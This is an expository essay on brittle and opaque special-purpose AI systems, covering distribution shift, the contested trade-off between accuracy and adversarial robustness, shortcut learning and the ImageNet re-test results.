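# Brittle and opaque special-purpose AI systems, and the trade-off between narrow performance and robustness

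## What makes an AI system special-purpose, brittle and opaque

A special-purpose AI system is trained and used for a single task, such as playing Go, reading X-rays or forecasting the weather. Many do that task at least as well as human experts. Many are also brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply after a change that a competent person would handle easily. And many are opaque, in that nobody, including their developers, can say how they get from input to output.

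A system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, was special-purpose, brittle and opaque. During development it did as well as certified ophthalmologists. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) reports that in clinics in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs of patients' eyes because the lighting was poor. The system was a deep neural network, and neither its developers nor the clinic staff could tell from its inner workings why it gave the grades it did. It is hard to say whether the system had to be less robust to be this accurate, and answering that starts with how developers build such a system.

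### Training and the held-out test

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear step. The last layer produces an answer, such as a probability of disease. The weights are random at first, so the early answers are useless.

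To improve them, the developers collect examples, each an input x with its correct answer y. They choose a loss function ℓ, a formula that turns the gap between the network's answer f(x) and the correct one into a number. A program then computes the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that average, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In practice it does this on small batches of examples, over and over. The technique for working out the directions is backpropagation, and there is nothing mysterious about it: as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out, students in a first course often have to program it themselves.

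The quantity is an average, so a kind of case that makes up one in ten thousand examples hardly affects it. The system can use any pattern that lowers the average, even one a doctor would not accept as a reason.

A low loss on the training examples might only mean that the network has memorised them. Developers therefore split their data at random into three parts before training. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set to settle choices that training leaves open, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use the error on it to estimate the error on new cases. Freiesleben and Grote state that this estimate is valid only if the new cases follow the same distribution as the old ones. A random split draws the test cases from the same hospitals, cameras and years as the training cases, so the test measures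 in-distribution accuracy.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, describes a company that wanted a blood test for a disease found mainly in older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A network could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly. A held-out test would have shown similarly high accuracy, because its samples would also have come from sick older men and healthy students. The groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking, and any of these could have been a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

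The same chapter gives the general argument in an extreme form. Suppose the training cases come from a distribution p_S(x, y) and the cases in use come from another, p_T(x, y). Both contain the same pictures of cats and dogs at the same frequencies, but every label is switched in p_T. The held-out score depends only on p_S, so it is the same whether or not the labels are switched in use. The example is unrealistic, but it proves that a held-out score cannot by itself support any claim about another source of cases. Such a claim also requires an assumption about how the two sources relate, and evidence for that assumption.

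### Three ways for the cases to change

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. Its form depends on which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the right answer for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, developers might train a cat detector on photographs and then run it on cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list less obvious causes, including a blurred camera, fog heavier than the designers allowed for, and a software module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

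In label shift, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, flu causes much the same cough in July as in January, but a cough in January is far more likely to be flu. A system trained on winter data will therefore diagnose flu too often in summer.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input. The same soft drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States, so a system trained on the names customers use in one region will mislabel the drink in another.

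Researchers use the term "label shift" in different ways. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a COVID-19 predictor built on data from 2020, when a dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of the disease, and then used on the variants of 2022, which caused those symptoms less often. Under the textbook definition, this is not label shift, because the symptoms that go with the disease have changed.

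The forms also differ in how far developers can repair them. For covariate shift, they can weight each training example by p_T(x)/p_S(x), so that inputs common in the new setting count for more. Estimating this ratio requires only unlabelled inputs from the new setting. The method fails where p_S(x) is zero. For example, if the training set contains no cartoons, reweighting it will not help the system handle them. Label shift has a similar correction, under stronger assumptions. For a severe concept shift, developers can do little except collect new labels and retrain.

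### Robust to what?

Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is a relation, not a property of a system alone. A complete claim of robustness must specify what should stay stable (usually accuracy in use), what varies (say, the make of X-ray machine), over what range it varies, and how much loss is tolerable. In their notation, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a range D if setting M to any value in D changes T by no more than a tolerance α. For example, if the tolerance is two percentage points of accuracy, a COVID-19 detector that loses no more than that across five named scanners is robust to that change, but it may still fail on children or on a sixth scanner. The tolerance depends on the use, so a tool for clinical decisions has to meet a stricter one than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

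It matters a great deal who or what picks the changed cases. To measure average-case robustness, testers take changed inputs as they naturally turn up (dimmer rooms, new cameras, older patients) and compute the mean loss. For worst-case robustness they assume an opponent, who searches a permitted set of alterations Δ for the one that does most damage to each input. The quantity of interest is then the mean of

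max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y).

A model's average robustness can differ greatly from its worst-case robustness. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of noise, too faint for people to see, that makes a model classify moles as malignant with high confidence. Random noise of the same strength would almost never produce the damaging pattern, so a model can do very well on the average measure and very badly on the worst-case one. Attackers are a serious concern for the maker of a driverless car, but hardly one for an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus. Freiesleben and Grote add that defences against such attacks may lower accuracy in ordinary conditions, because they remove features that help the prediction. This is one reason people suspect that accuracy and robustness trade off.

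### Opacity, and whom it affects

A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because the reader lacks the training to follow it, or because the model is so large and tangled that even a trained reader with full access cannot follow it. Publishing the system solves the first problem, and hiring an expert solves the second. Only the third also prevents the developers from understanding the system. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) uses the term shallow opacity when a bank refuses a loan and will not say why, because the bank could find the reasons if it wanted to.

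Trained networks are opaque even to their developers because, as Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the final values of the weights. They can print out every weight, but this rarely helps, since the weights interact nonlinearly and the patterns that matter may not correspond to single weights. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that a trained network is fully transparent as mathematics, a formula that anyone can write down and compute, but lacks an intelligible interpretation in terms of the thing it is about. The rules of the training process are also public and simple, yet *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even with full access to the learning mechanism, researchers cannot explain how a network came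 to learn what it did.

Philosophers were discussing opacity before the rise of deep learning. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces the idea to Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2004 about computer simulations whose steps mostly cannot be inspected directly. He later defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to explaining the result. This kind of opacity can be temporary. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes his stronger notion, essential opacity, in which the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Zednik takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power, and so expects better tools to make fewer processes essentially opaque.

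Wood and Rebera (2026) are less hopeful. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, they argue that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. They call a system opaque in practice when it has too many weights for a competent person to work through, or when its makers replace it before anyone has finished. They call it opaque in principle when no human could be in a position to understand it. The claim about opacity in practice is hard to dispute, but the claim about opacity in principle is weaker. Their main reason for it is that training sets part of the program without a human necessarily overseeing it. This shows that nobody has worked out what the weights do, but not that nobody could. Humphreys and his co-author Ramón Alvarado give a better reason, which is that the patterns inside a network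 need not match any concept that people have a word for. But they treat it as an open question whether some of those patterns are permanently unknowable, and that seems right.

Special-purpose systems don't have to be opaque in either sense. Wood and Rebera make exceptions for small trained models, which can be simple enough to read, and for programs built from explicit rules.

### Brittle but readable: the expert systems of the 1980s

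Expert systems are programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called them "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984). He meant that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and that they usually gave no sign when they were operating outside it.

McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Each of its rules specified an action to carry out if a pattern matched the facts about the patient, and the program could show its reasoning for the physician to accept or reject. When used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and as well as experts in bacterial disease. Yet for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing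 else. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before that. When a user entered a bacterium that was not in its database, the program replied "unrecognized response". The second failure is safer because the physician can see it, whereas the tetracycline recommendation looked like any other. The ungraded photographs in Thailand were also visible failures.

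MYCIN was brittle even though people could read its rules, so opacity cannot be what makes a system brittle. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2022) find that programs of the 1980s and networks trained on enormous amounts of data fail in the same way just outside their expertise, and they blame a lack of common sense in both. An opaque system can also be robust. Auditors can use X-rays and correct diagnoses to check whether a model's accuracy holds up across several X-ray machines, without an explanation of its weights, though whether such a check is enough to justify using an opaque model is disputed.

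Opacity makes a system's mistakes harder to foresee. A reader of MYCIN's rules could see that the program had no representation of illness or death, and could guess what kinds of mistakes would result. Wood and Rebera warn that users of a large network may not even know which mistakes are possible.

### The case for narrow systems

Building systems this way still has advantages. A narrow system can be finished and then left unchanged. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a cat door with a camera, whose detector the developers train, install and never update. If its weights stay fixed, an error rate measured before the sale comes from the same detector the customer uses. The task is also bounded, so testers can define what counts as a case and what counts as an error.

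Given both, we can measure reliability by counting errors, without examining how the system works inside. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero errors in 3,000 such cases therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that the error rate is no more than about one in a thousand. This calculation is much harder for a system that people may ask to do anything, because there is no settled population of cases to draw from.

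In the safety engineering procedure that Hodge and colleagues describe, developers first define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. They then analyze the hazards and derive safety requirements for each component. Independent testers check the trained model against those requirements, and the results go into a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, which must be approved before deployment. The guarantees apply only within the domain, so brittleness outside it is tolerable as long as the system stays inside. Staying inside is easy for some tasks. Brachman and Levesque concede that brittleness may not matter much in a program that only plays chess, which never has to deal with anything beyond the board. A car that can drive anywhere loses this advantage, because its domain includes any conditions it might meet.

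A system with fixed behaviour can also fail when its surroundings change. Camera lenses wear, and a shop's recommendation system that isn't updated keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring systems throughout their working lives, though they admit that it is not simple to tell when a system has left its domain.

A system can also fail inside its domain, which they illustrate with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, and the safety case never covered it. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the domain, as is a European sign that the model failed to learn because the developers had tuned its settings for the best overall score. The approval covers both European signs even though the model fails on them. An average error rate is unlikely to reveal these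 failures because a rare sign barely affects it.

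## Mathematical arguments for and against a trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial task and gives a short proof that no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust on it. Critics accept the proof, but there is disagreement over whether real tasks resemble the artificial one, and whether the accuracy that developers lose when they train for robustness has some other cause, such as too little data or too small a model.

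### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

Each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability (for example, sick or healthy), and d + 1 features. The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The d weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, independently of one another. In this example, p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1.

A single weak feature is nearly useless, since its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 weak features keeps the mean at 0.1y but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√900, or 1/30, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for a classifier that uses only the strong feature.

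Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2, which is small compared with the weak features' standard deviation of 1. Subtracting 0.2y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.1y to −0.1y. The average of the weak features is then centered three of its own standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the averaging classifier is right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't flip its sign, and a classifier that relies on it alone keeps its 95% accuracy.

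A cleverer mixture of the features does not escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's standard accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered cases) is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against shifts of 2η or more is at most

δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the multiplier p/(1 − p) is 19. A standard accuracy of 99% (δ = 1%) caps robust accuracy at 19%, and a standard accuracy of 96% caps it at 76%. At 95% the cap is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves, so the bound is tight there.

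In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong feature is wrong while the weak ones come from the distribution for the correct label. A classifier that makes at most 1% errors overall can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases, because 1% is a fifth of 5%. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. In the 95% of attacked cases where the strong feature is right, the classifier therefore gets the same kind of conflicting evidence and follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, so these cases add at most 95% × 1/5 = 19% to its accuracy under attack. In the other 5% of attacked cases, both the strong and weak features indicate the wrong label. A classifier could get those right only by making mistakes on ordinary cases where all the evidence agrees, which would use up its allowed errors for very little gain in accuracy under attack.

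More data would not help, since the theorem covers every classifier, including one built with exact knowledge of the distribution. Ordinary training also does not find the robust classifier by itself. For slightly more informative weak features (η of at least 4/√d), Tsipras and colleagues show that a support vector machine, a standard method for fitting a linear boundary between two classes, scores above 99% on ordinary cases and below 1% under attack. Developers have to train a classifier on attacked cases for it to score p on both.

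Training on attacked cases is called adversarial training. At each step, the program searches for the permitted alteration that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input. In the 2018 experiments, an ordinary network correctly classified 92.2% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, but none when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.6%. The drop fits the theorem, but it could have other causes.

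### The same reversal without an attacker

The attacker in the proof subtracts the same multiple of the label from every weak feature and uses no other information about the individual case, so a change of setting could shift the features in the same way.

Suppose the 900 weak features are faint traces of which scanner took an X-ray and how staff positioned the patient. In the first hospital, sicker patients tend to go to one scanner, so each trace is weakly correlated with the correct diagnosis. In a second hospital, sicker patients tend to go to the other scanner, and the correlations are reversed. This is an extreme concept shift, in which the means change from 0.1y to −0.1y, as they did under the attack. Averaging the weak features now gives 0.1% accuracy, while the strong feature still gives 95%. Any classifier with 99% accuracy in the first hospital gets at most 19% in the second.

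For this to happen the weak features must reverse together, which an attacker arranges on purpose. If only a fraction q of them reverse, the mean of their average is η(1 − 2q)y. With a tenth reversed, accuracy is still about 99.2%. With a quarter reversed it is about 93.3%, just below what the strong feature achieves alone, and with half reversed the classifier is no better than chance. Relying on many weak features is therefore fairly safe if they come from unrelated sources, but dangerous if they share a cause, such as a scanner.

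The model also assumes that the strong feature is the reliable one, which isn't true in general. The strong feature is reliable in the model because a shift of 0.2 is too small to turn +1 into −1, but the shift in a feature between hospitals has no such limit. In the blood test whose healthy samples came from students, age would have been a very strong feature, even though it was a shortcut. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens using only the few pixels most correlated with the label, and found it more robust to small pixel changes than an adversarially trained one. Selecting features this way is a simple defence against small alterations, but correlation in the training data does not show which features will still predict the label elsewhere.

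### Are real classes close together?

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into two parts. Natural error counts the inputs it misclassifies even without an attack. Boundary error counts the inputs it classifies correctly but that are close enough to the boundary between two classes for a permitted alteration to move them across. Whether developers can remove the boundary error without adding natural error depends on the size of the gap between the classes.

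*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between classes in image datasets. It calls data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, where the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 apart, while attacks in experiments usually change pixels by at most 0.031. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the figures were 0.737 and 0.1. Two other image collections were also r-separated, with r set to the usual attack size, after the researchers removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

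If the classes are r-separated, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, and Yang and colleagues give an explicit one. It computes the distance from an image to each class and picks the nearest. If an image of a cat is altered by less than r, the altered image is less than r from the cat class. Every dog image was at least 2r from the original, so it is more than r from the altered image, and the classifier still answers "cat". The classifier's scores are the distances divided by r, so they change by at most 1/r per unit of change in the image. Such a function is called Lipschitz with constant 1/r, and a smaller constant means a smoother function.

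"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" replies that the artificial data used by Tsipras and colleagues is not separated. The strong feature is sometimes wrong, and normal distributions have no outer limit, so a sick and a healthy case can have almost identical features. The paper concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

I̶t is doubtful that the measurements support so much.

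Their theorem is about the whole distribution, but they measured only a finite sample, as they acknowledge. The artificial data shows how much this difference can matter. In a sample of 50,000 cases with 900 features each, even the closest sick and healthy cases will typically differ by about 3 in at least one feature, some fifteen times the attacker's 0.2. The sample would easily pass the separation test, but the theorem rules out an accurate and robust classifier for the distribution it came from. We would therefore expect well-separated images if no trade-off existed, but we could also see them if one did.

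Their training experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their split of the error, correctly classified about 91% of attacked training images but only 49% of attacked test images, so its robustness generalised poorly. The researchers then added dropout, a common remedy for poor generalisation that switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES network's accuracy on unaltered images from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both rose, at least part of the earlier loss of accuracy came from the training method. Part of the loss remained, since ordinary training with dropout still reached 96.7% on unaltered images.

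### Too little data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes the lower accuracy of robust models to the need to generalise from finite data. It argues that extra training cases can make a model less accurate even when their labels are correct.

Adding a correctly labelled training case can raise a model's error on new cases. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + 2x₃, and a second feature, x₂, has no effect. With few training cases and many features, some features will hardly vary in the training set, so let x₂ and x₃ be zero in every training case. The data then fixes the weight on x₁ at 1 and leaves the other two weights open. A common fitting rule chooses the smallest weights that match the data, so it sets both to 0. If one correctly labelled case is added with x₁ = 0, x₂ = x₃ = 1 and y = 2, the two open weights must add up to 2, and the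 smallest pair that does so is 1 and 1. The weight on x₃ is now closer to its true value, but the model also uses x₂. If x₂ and x₃ are uncorrelated among new cases, with mean zero and variances of 10 and 1, the mean squared error rises from 4 to 11.

Adversarial training also adds altered inputs with correct labels, and it can do the same damage. The 2020 paper's remedy is robust self-training, in which the ordinary model first labels a large supply of unlabelled cases. A second model must then fit all the labelled cases, including the added one, while staying as close as possible to the first model's answers on the unlabelled ones. Because x₂ varies a lot in the unlabelled cases, the second model puts little weight on it. In the example, the weights are about 0.18 and 1.82, and the error falls to about 0.36, well below the original 4. The paper proves that robust self-training eliminates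 the trade-off in linear regression without noise.

That proof assumes that one rule is correct for ordinary and altered cases alike, and that the labels contain no errors. Tsipras and colleagues assume that no such rule exists. Both theorems are true, and a real task may be closer to either set of assumptions. In the 2018 experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. This may seem to be evidence against a shortage of data as the cause of the trade-off, but the 2020 paper describes related work on a simple model in which the drop in accuracy first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing. Experiments that stop at the size of an existing dataset therefore can't show whether the drop is permanent or would eventually disappear with more data.

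### Smoothness and the size of the model

A smooth function is harder to fool with small alterations to its input because its output can't change abruptly. To fit n training examples at all, a model needs roughly n weights. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input features. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so the requirement would rise from about 60,000 weights to about 47 million, ignoring constant factors.

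*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states the result as a lower bound. A model with m weights that fits n data points in d dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(nd/m). With few weights the function must be steep somewhere, and it can be gentle everywhere only when m approaches nd.

The proof needs several assumptions. The model's error on the labels must be below the noise level, which means it has memorised some of the noise. Its output must depend smoothly on its weights, and the weights must not be enormous. The data must also satisfy isoperimetry, a property of normal distributions in many dimensions, where any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function has trouble fitting labels that vary randomly. Without isoperimetry the requirement may be much weaker, and the 2022 paper finds that a number of weights proportional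 to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for general bounded data. For a dataset the size of MNIST, that expression is about 1.01, which is almost no restriction. The same paper reports that Das and colleagues have extended the law to loss functions common in classification.

The law describes a trade-off between smoothness and model size, so a developer who can train a larger model may not have to give up accuracy. This is encouraging for robustness to small alterations, but less so for large changes, such as a new hospital or heavy fog, where a smooth function can still give the wrong answer. Models with more weights can also be less accurate on minority groups in the data, according to the abstract of *Tradeoffs between Robustness and Accuracy*, an Institute for Advanced Study workshop talk.

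### Specialists and generalists

Besides being vulnerable to small alterations, a special-purpose system may lack information that its task never required. A program that only has to find pneumonia in X-rays can fail to distinguish a cracked rib from an intact one, and nobody will notice until someone needs it to assess ribs.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) formalizes this idea for models that predict the next word or word fragment in a text. In this formalization, the world can be in one of a finite number of states, and a model's internal encoding distinguishes some states and merges others. If the model merges two states that require different predictions, it has to compromise between them, and its loss rises above the unavoidable minimum. Merging states does not increase its loss if its task requires the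 same predictions in both.

The theorem compares a specialist, trained on one task, with a generalist that has no excess loss on an equal mixture of all the tasks. The generalist then has no excess loss on any single task, so it matches every specialist on that specialist's task. If a specialist has merged two states, its excess loss on any task that requires distinguishing them is at least their combined probability times the average difference between the predictions they require, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose each state has probability 10%, and in half of all contexts they require opposite answers with certainty. The divergence is then 1 bit in those contexts, and the specialist's excess loss is at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 bits per prediction.

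A specialist can merge such states, but the theorem does not imply that it will. Dalla Riva shows that the simplest encoding without excess loss merges all states that are equivalent for the task, but he leaves open whether real training favors simple encodings strongly enough to reach it. In one of his experiments, a tiny language model trained on program code without its brackets could not tell correctly bracketed code from code with the brackets shuffled (a score of −0.002, where zero means no difference). The score was 0.46 when a tenth of the bracket-containing code kept its brackets, and 0.78 when all of it did. He also proves that two predictors can have the same optimal loss in training and disagree in contexts that training never included. This is a form of underspecification, in which models that do equally well on the same test behave differently elsewhere.

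The result that a generalist wins depends on it having room for every distinction. *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (Stiles and Wornell, 2026) gets a different result by limiting that room. In its model, the inputs and tasks follow normal distributions, and the system may keep only R bits of information about each input. This does not directly limit the number of weights or the amount of computation. The paper proves that, under two conditions, a specialist beats a generalist when R is small enough and loses when R is large enough. The directions in the data that the specialist records must matter more than average for the tasks on which the two compete, and they must leave out something those tasks need.

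One of their examples has 16 independent features. The generalist spreads its bits evenly over all of them, and the specialist spends its bits on four directions that overlap by 60% with those the tasks need. The share of uncertainty left in a direction that matters is

- 2^(−R/8) for the generalist;
- 0.6 × 2^(−R/2) + 0.4 for the specialist.

At 4 bits, the generalist has 71% of the uncertainty left and the specialist has 55%. At 16 bits, the generalist is down to 25%, while the specialist has leveled off just above 40% because it never records the rest of the information. The two formulas give the same value at about 10 bits.

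In the same paper, the best encoding favours common tasks that need only moderate precision when the budget is small, but may put rare tasks that reward high precision first when the budget is large. In one example with a common task and a rare one, any single fixed training target within a broad class leads to a loss more than 5.67 times the optimum at one of two budgets. The example needs extremely strong signals. If no task's signal is more than twice as strong as its noise, one well-chosen fixed target keeps the loss within 16% of the optimum at every budget.

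The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that concentrating on a narrower task usually brings larger gains, because other tasks compete for the model's capacity or pull its weights in conflicting directions. It gives the protein-structure system AlphaFold as an example. The argument is plausible when capacity is scarce. When capacity is plentiful, Dalla Riva's theorem implies that a generalist need not, in principle, perform worse than a specialist, though it does not show that training will find a generalist that good.

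### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready, show that every learning method does equally well on unseen inputs when we average over all possible ways of labelling them. In a simple case, there are ten possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learning program sees the labels of seven. The other three labels can take 2³ = 8 combinations. Whatever the program predicts for those three inputs, it gets exactly half the labels right on average across the eight combinations, the same as random guessing.

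So no method can succeed on new cases without some assumption about how they relate to the old ones, as the example of cats and dogs with switched labels showed.

Under the no-free-lunch theorems, a system can become better at reading X-rays without becoming worse at anything people care about. The theorems average performance over all possible labellings with equal weight, and almost all labellings are noise in which similar inputs have unrelated labels. One method can therefore beat another on every task that people actually have and do worse only on meaningless ones. The theorems give no reason to expect a trade-off between accuracy in one hospital and accuracy in the next.

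### From idealised data to real systems

Proofs about idealised data are useful for refuting general claims. Tsipras and colleagues refute the claim that enough accuracy or enough data always brings robustness, and the nearest-class construction refutes the claim that robustness always requires giving up accuracy. Neither proof establishes the size of any trade-off in a particular X-ray system, because that depends on whether the system's data meets the proof's assumptions.

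Some tasks, such as Go, by definition have no inherent trade-off between performance and robustness, since perfect play exists and no opponent could exploit it. For photographs and X-rays, the assumptions that rule out a trade-off are harder to check. Human vision seems to show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because faint noise doesn't make people mistake a cat for a dog. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier can have good accuracy, but not whether it can match the best models on those benchmarks.

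Training may not find a classifier that is both robust and accurate, even where one exists. Yang and colleagues mention a construction by Bubeck and two co-authors in which finding such a classifier takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate. A developer with a fixed computing budget would face a trade-off in practice, even though a classifier with both properties exists.

Most of these theorems also concern tiny changes to every feature, which are convenient to analyse but are a small part of what goes wrong in use. Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security, and that driving a car requires a much broader kind of robustness. When a system moves to a new hospital, the artificial task suggests checking how much of its accuracy comes from features that share a cause, and whether that cause will be the same there. The second check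 requires cases from the new hospital.

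## Image classifiers tested on changed data

To test whether image classifiers trade robustness for accuracy, researchers have scored hundreds or thousands of models on held-out photographs from the same source as their training data, then on photographs from another source. The models that score best on the familiar photographs mostly score best on the unfamiliar ones too, which suggests that accuracy does not generally come at the expense of robustness. Exceptions tend to occur where the training data contains a strong shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in that data but not reliably elsewhere.

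### Shortcut learning

A network that recognises cows in ordinary photographs may fail on a cow standing on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that if most training photographs of cows also show grass, a network can identify cows by detecting grass. For the same reason, a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of sheep.

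Suppose developers train a network to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. In 95% of the photographs the cow is on grass or the camel is on sand, and in the other 5% the backgrounds are swapped. The network can also judge the animal's shape, but is right only 90% of the time, whatever the background. The two cues conflict in 14% of the photographs. In 9.5% the background is right and the shape judgement is wrong (0.95 × 0.10), and in 4.5% the reverse is true (0.05 × 0.90). When the shape looks like a cow's but the background is sand, the network therefore minimises its average loss by giving "camel" a probability of 9.5/14, or 68%. It gets a cow on a beach wrong because "camel" is the best answer for the training data.

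A held-out test drawn from the same data as the training set can't reveal that a classifier identifies animals by their backgrounds. Suppose a classifier that relies on the background scores 95% on this test and one that relies on the animal's shape scores 90%. Developers who keep the higher-scoring model will keep the one that uses the shortcut. On photographs where each animal appears equally often on grass and on sand, the background classifier drops to 50% and the shape classifier stays at 90%.

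If the shape judgement were right 98% of the time, the network would be more accurate if it followed shape whenever shape and background conflict. But the shape judgement may never get that good, because once the network can classify most photographs correctly from the background, little loss remains to adjust the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss function for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor.

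In one experiment, a small network learned to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore be used to tell them apart: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance when position no longer indicated shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used position in this way. Developers can therefore sometimes block such a shortcut through the design of the network, if they know it exists.

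Collecting more photographs from the same source doesn't help, because 95% of the new cows will also be on grass. Changing the mix of backgrounds does help, but again someone has to know which feature to vary.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still describes reliance on shortcuts as quite common across machine learning benchmarks, and notes that a high average accuracy can go with unacceptably low accuracy for some subgroups. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared training methods on three benchmarks with built-in shortcuts, using only a few unlabelled images from the new setting. Most methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper's own method did much better, with reported gains over ordinary training of 38.9% on Waterbirds, a synthetic set of birds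 on land and water backgrounds, and 49.5% on photographs of celebrities. The gain on coloured digits was only 6.6%, so even a method built for the problem may help much less with some shortcuts than with others.

### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set, and tried to keep everything but the images the same. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and by then researchers had been comparing models on the same test images for almost a decade. For the new set, the team searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for images from a similar period and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed the named object.

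Nearly every model lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The same exercise with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, led to drops of 3 to 15 points. Sampling error, about one point either way for 10,000 images, is far too small to explain these drops.

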